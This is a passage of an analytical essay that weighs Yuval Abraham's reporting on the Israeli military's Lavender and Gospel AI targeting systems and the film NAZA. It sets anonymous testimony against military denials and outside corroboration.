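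This is a better explanation than the emotional detachment Abraham described in 2024, because it can account for an officer who knows who is in the house and approves the strike anyway. It also suggests a more definite role for AI, although he doesn't say so explicitly on the podcast. If each soldier needs a militant to aim at, a system that marks 37,000 people as militants gives soldiers a justification for striking each of them.

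But the evidence for it is thin. He says these soldiers "statistically" belong to the centre-left but gives no statistics, and people willing to talk to a critical journalist aren't a random sample. The comparison with right-wing soldiers is even weaker, because most of the 24 soldiers in *NAZA* come from the elite he is describing.

### From war crimes to genocide

In December 2023 Abraham said that Hamas's "very real war crimes" did not justify Israel's, and that international law experts would call the bombing policies war crimes. On CBC in April 2024, he spoke of "extreme war crimes" and said he felt ashamed as an Israeli. He also said he knew three people who were murdered on 7 October, including one he had grown up with. By the podcast of late 2025, he was calling the war a genocide.

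A single unlawful strike can be a war crime, but genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Proof that officers knew civilians would die is not enough to establish genocide.

On the podcast, Abraham relies partly on multiplying 40,000 houses by 20 deaths, which he says amounts to the annihilation of a society. That total is the most the rules permitted, which doesn't establish what the people who set them wanted. The statements he cites from Israeli leaders are more relevant to intent. He recalls Netanyahu speaking of destroying Gaza's houses so that people would have nowhere to return to. He also recalls Aharon Haliva, who headed military intelligence, saying that Israel needed to kill 50 Palestinians for every Israeli killed on 7 October, even if they were children.

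In their 2026 essay, Abraham and Szor go further and call the mass killing of civilians "premeditated, calculated, and intentional". They argue that the targeted militant was really the "collateral" matter, since in many cases he turned out not to be in the house, and that "the killing itself was the point." Abraham similarly told Driessen that the killing of civilians is built into the system and that the war is directed against Gaza's population.

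This differs from his 2023 claim that somebody had decided that hitting a target justified a child's death. He now presents the target as close to a pretext. Strikes where the target was absent are weak evidence for this, because carelessness would also lead to such strikes, and he attributed one such case to carelessness in 2024. The officer's statement to the filmmakers that "the objective is to destroy" is better evidence, though it shows how he understood the objective rather than what he was ordered to do. In addition to their own interviews, Abraham and Szor cite a UN commission, leading human rights groups and scholars that have also described the war as a genocide. Abraham's reporting is most useful for showing how the army organised the killing, but whether it was genocide depends on much more than how the army chose its targets.

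Driessen asked him about *Shoah*, Claude Lanzmann's 1985 documentary on the Holocaust. Abraham said that he and Szor, like Lanzmann, insisted on having people describe step by step what they did. He doesn't think the Holocaust and the events in Gaza are the same, but he sees patterns common to all genocides, including the dehumanisation of entire groups. In their statement on La Biennale di Venezia's page for the film *NAZA* (2026), the directors likewise ask how one group of people allows "the total dehumanisation of another".

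### Microsoft, the press and the public

The most concrete penalty Abraham describes came from Microsoft. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's public cloud. Reiff said on the +972 Magazine podcast that the army had used such material to plan air strikes. Microsoft independently confirmed the reporting and cut off the unit's access to some of its services. Abraham said it was the first time a big American technology company had imposed this kind of sanction. In April 2024, +972 Magazine had already published an article in which experts implicated global technology firms along with Israel's top commanders.

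A supplier can evidently act faster than a court, but Unit 8200 only lost a service, which is far from holding anyone responsible for a death. The case was also about stored phone calls, not Lavender. On the podcast, Abraham talks more about the effect in Israel than about Microsoft's share of the blame. He said Israeli media had doubted the story and took it seriously only after Microsoft acted.

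Abraham has long criticized the Israeli media. In 2024 he told The New Yorker that self-censorship restricts Israeli journalism more than the military censor does. On the podcast he recalled that much of the Israeli coverage of Lavender had expressed admiration for the technology. The Jerusalem Post reported that when Raviv Drucker of Israel's Channel 13 challenged him over *NAZA* in September 2026, Abraham asked him why no Israeli television investigation had examined the collateral damage policy in three years.

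He blames the public too. The headline of Público's *Yuval Abraham*, a Spanish interview about the film, quotes him as saying that most of Israeli society, starting with the left-wing parties, ignores or justifies the genocide. This accusation is much broader than his case against the people who wrote the protocols, and harder to act on, because a court can't try a whole society.

*NAZA* won the special jury prize at Venice on 12 September 2026, and Abraham criticised the film's detractors in his acceptance speech, according to i24NEWS's *Gaza documentary ‘NAZA’ wins special jury prize at Venice* (2026). The Italian headline of Zazoom's *Naza vince il Premio speciale della Giuria a Venezia* (2026) quotes him as saying that Israelis had killed more children during the festival and that "your government" was trying to boycott the film. The directors' statement for the festival ends with a call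 to "break that silence", which is also the theme of the *Dagens Nyheter* headline. Abraham hopes that Israelis will listen to their own soldiers, but he told Driessen it was wrong that people would listen to Israelis and not to Palestinians in Gaza. He said that in a just world he and Szor wouldn't have had to make the film, because Palestinians had already documented everything.

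## How well does the evidence support what he says?

Most of what Abraham says about Lavender and the Gospel comes from people he can't name. The 2023 article relied on seven current and former members of the intelligence community, and the 2024 article relied on six officers. Other journalists have since confirmed parts of his account, especially the looser limit on civilian deaths. His figures for Lavender, 37,000 names and a 10% error rate, still depend on his own sources.

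### Anonymous officers and the military censor

Abraham said on the +972 Magazine podcast that he wants at least three sources before he publishes a claim based only on testimony. He often has four or five, and has sometimes had 12. A document, a video or a WhatsApp group may be enough if he can authenticate it. Single strikes are the hardest to confirm, because he has to find three people who know what happened and how many civilian deaths the army authorised. He said he has held back stories he was sure were true because he was one source short.

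This rule protects well against a source who lies or misremembers. It helps less if all three people worked in the same unit and repeat what everyone there believed. Some of the most quoted details, such as an officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each name, also come from only one witness.

Abraham usually makes the first contact with his sources. At a journalism festival in Perugia in April 2025, covered in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, he divided them into two groups. Some joined up after 7 October, soon felt they were taking part in atrocities, and wanted Israelis to know. Others see nothing wrong with what they did, and "they just talk". Both groups describe the same practices, which is reassuring because the second group has little reason to invent a scandal. But readers can't tell which group a given quotation comes from. Abraham also talks to people for up to six hours, uses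 little of what they tell him, and says his investigations focus on exposing war crimes, so an officer's account of a careful, uneventful week would probably not make it into an article.

Abraham tells people who distrust anonymous sources that he always tries to get names, that some Israeli officials have confirmed stories on the record, and that larger news organisations later verified much of his work. The strength of that last point depends on how independent those organisations were. The New York Times did its own interviews, but the Guardian is a weaker check because it worked from material Abraham had shared and later co-produced his film. He tells people who object to shielding men who admit to crimes that there would be no story without anonymity.

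Israeli law also requires +972 to submit articles on security matters to the military censor. An officer goes through the text by phone, paragraph by paragraph, and says what to delete. The magazine is not allowed to reveal which articles the censor changed. Abraham and his editors sometimes get a detail past the censor by finding an obscure Hebrew publication that has already printed it. They also gather enough testimonies to support a story even if the censor deletes two or three.

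Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said in Perugia that the censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. He worries more about the stories that journalists don't investigate because they expect the censor to stop them.

Abraham says the reality is worse than what he can publish, though he calls this his intuition. He may be right, but nobody can check the deleted passages, and an army might also want to hide details of how it verifies targets. The censor's approval doesn't mean that an article is accurate, because the censor reviews it for security.

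### The military's denials

The military answered the Lavender reporting in a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The military says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It says analysts must independently examine each target, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike separately and not proceed if the harm would be excessive. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

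The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) later published a longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026. It says an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the military, the Gospel suggests buildings for analysts to examine, Lavender connects existing information about people, and neither may be the sole basis for choosing a target. The military says both tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

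Much of the military's response describes what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war. The military also calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously, but this doesn't contradict his sources, who said a person approved each name, very quickly. The military does not address the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names or the 10% error rate in either statement. Its denial about killing people at home doesn't contradict the sources either, because they described permission to bomb tens of thousands of men in their houses, not an order to kill that many.

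Two of the denials do contradict him. The military says it assesses civilian harm for each strike and never by category, while his sources recalled fixed numbers of civilian deaths allowed for each rank of target. The military also told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

### What the 2023 lecture proves

Abraham answers that last denial with a recorded lecture given at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023 by an officer identified as Colonel Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's AI centre. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system "that knows how to locate dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

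According to The Jerusalem Post, he also said that his unit started with known groups, identified their personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. During the May 2021 war in Gaza, these methods helped produce 200 new targets, and the unit updated the system about 150 times.

Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The software gets examples of suspected militants, but everyone else is unlabelled and could be a civilian or a militant nobody has found. The organisation thinks the system in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

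The lecture proves that Unit 8200 had software that picked out suspected militants by their resemblance to known ones, had used it in Gaza, and was still using it eight months before the war. This makes the flat denial of April 2024 very hard to believe, unless the army had abandoned the system in between. The description "simply a database" is at best incomplete.

But the lecture can't show how officers treated the system's output after 7 October. The colonel spoke of 200 targets. The evidence that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, and that officers did little checking, is still the testimony of Abraham's sources.

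### Can both accounts be true?

The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott thinks the military's account and that of Abraham's sources can largely both be true. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, he argues that the military correctly describes what the tools are for and how targeting should work, while Abraham's sources describe what people did with the tools in a great hurry. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the reported 20-second checks.

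Elliott's own evidence is the pace of the bombing. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. (This is more than Abraham's figures imply for the first five days, another sign that the army's target counts aren't consistent.) Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the army's procedures, has said that no more than about 50 military lawyers were available. Elliott guesses that ten were on duty for targeting at any one time, which would have given each lawyer less than 17 minutes per target.

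Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files and said armies don't need a lawyer for every one, especially in a large war. Cox also defended close cooperation between intelligence and operations staff, which Elliott had called risky, and criticised him for trusting unnamed sources. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of those early strikes can have been urgent.

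Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers proves little. Timing is a bigger problem for Elliott's calculation. The pace of the first 100 hours suggests hasty work, but it can't confirm how officers later handled Lavender's names, because the army approved the system's lists for general use only about two weeks into the war. Elliott's explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same anonymous officers for its account of the practice, so it doesn't corroborate them.

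In a 2026 Jerusalem Post interview, Matías Rott defended the military's AI as a way to plan strikes that spare the neighbours. But Gabriel Colodro, who interviewed him, writes that the real dispute is over how much civilian harm the army allowed, how reliable its estimates were, and what happened when a prediction came close to the limit.

The available evidence on the estimates doesn't favour the army. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the figures, but they resembled what journalists had reported about its systems for planning attacks. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, summarising the New York Times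 investigation, says the army relied on contested methods to assess the risk to civilians. The Times also found that the army often failed to review the civilian harm after a strike, which partly supports the officer in *NAZA* who said "they never check".

### How his account has changed

Abraham has told the Lavender story many times, and some details have shifted.

| Point | Interviews in 2024 | Podcast in late 2025 | The Lavender article |
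| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People scanned | Perhaps over a million | More than two million, the whole population | Most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents |
| Could officers see why it chose someone? | Yes, but they didn't have to look | No, it was a "black box" | Officers had no duty to check the reasons or the raw intelligence |
| How long minimal checks lasted | Heaviest use for about two months | "many, many months" | The first weeks of the war |

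The later number of people scanned is closer to the article, although "most" residents is not quite everyone. The 2024 version is better on the other two points. "Black box" is a fair term for the way such software weighs its evidence, and Human Rights Watch uses it too. An officer might be able to read a man's messages but not work out why they led to a high score. But the podcast version makes it sound as if officers had nothing to look at, which understates their responsibility, because an officer who could have opened the file and didn't is more to blame than one who had no file.

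The article doesn't support Abraham's claim on the podcast that a quick check of the target's sex was the only supervision for "many, many months." He also said that at the beginning the army "had no idea" who was in Hamas, which can't be literally true because Lavender needed a list of suspected militants to learn from. He was speaking from memory to a sympathetic colleague, and none of these slips changes his central claim. But most of them make the army look worse, so anyone quoting the podcast should check the article first.

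### Outside evidence, claim by claim

The limit of 20 civilians has the best support. More than 25 of the people Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed had helped to choose or vet targets. According to Country News, the military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods remained lawful. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. The Times's reporting also supports Abraham's account of attacks on homes. It found that officers could now attack ordinary fighters at home among their relatives, whereas earlier rules had required them to wait until the men were alone outside.

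The evidence on the software is more mixed. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? is said to do, but did not confirm further technical details. It could not document when and where the army used any of the systems, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. It also drew on media reports and interviews with journalists, so its description of Lavender partly repeats Abraham's. On the Gospel, a Washington Post investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior officers had argued about the quality of the intelligence. RUSI adds that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between sectors and commanders in Gaza. The accounts of six officers can therefore show that a practice existed, but not that every unit followed it.

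A legal analysis depends even more on his reporting. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and a resemblance to known militants is weak grounds for deciding otherwise. But Rehak, a computer scientist, cites Abraham's investigation for the data behind the system. If analysts examined every name independently, as the military maintains, a high Lavender score would be only a lead, and the argument would be much weaker.

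Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) based the claim that 83% of the dead were civilians on a classified military database and the Gaza Health Ministry's death count. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, and the ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The listed fighters made up 17% of that total, and the reporters treated the remaining 83% as civilians. The military said the figures were incorrect but didn't specify which ones.

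An internal army record is harder to dismiss than an anonymous officer's account, but subtracting its count of dead fighters from the ministry's total gives only a rough count of civilian deaths. The result includes any fighters the army killed without identifying them. It leaves out civilians whose bodies are still under the rubble and any the database wrongly lists as fighters. If the true number of dead fighters were twice as high, about two thirds of the dead would still have been civilians. The figure is therefore good evidence that civilians made up most of the dead. But because it covers every kind of attack, it can't show how many people died because of Lavender or the Gospel.

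### *NAZA* and its reception

The film adds many more witnesses. In their essay about it, Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years. According to the synopsis from La Biennale di Venezia, the film includes people who "designed and operated" the systems, and designers should know things that an officer approving names would not.

*What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026), written for the monitoring group Action on Armed Violence, separates what was new in the film from what was already known. The main claims about Lavender, the bombing of homes and the permitted civilian deaths were all public by the end of 2024. On these points the film mostly adds more testimony. It is unclear how much more, because the witnesses are anonymous and some of the 24 may also have been sources for the articles, so they can't simply be added to the seven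 and six sources in the earlier articles.

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, objects that the film presents part of the targeting chain as the whole. He argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs into commanders' decisions. This is a reasonable warning about witnesses who mostly worked in intelligence, because they can describe the names and numbers they passed on but may not know why a commander accepted or refused a strike. His objection is weaker against the limit of 20 civilians, which came from the military leadership.

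Film critics were much more favourable. John Bleasdale gave *NAZA* five stars in Time Out and called it one of the year's best films. Screen Daily (2026) found it "wrenching" and credited its impact to a "slow accretion of devastating facts". Critics and the Venice jury that gave *NAZA* its prize can judge how well the film presents its testimony, but they cannot check what an unnamed officer says about a classified system.

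In Israel, Abraham and Szor have faced threats to revoke their citizenship. These threats give any officer thinking of speaking under his own name a good reason not to, but they have no bearing on whether the film is accurate.
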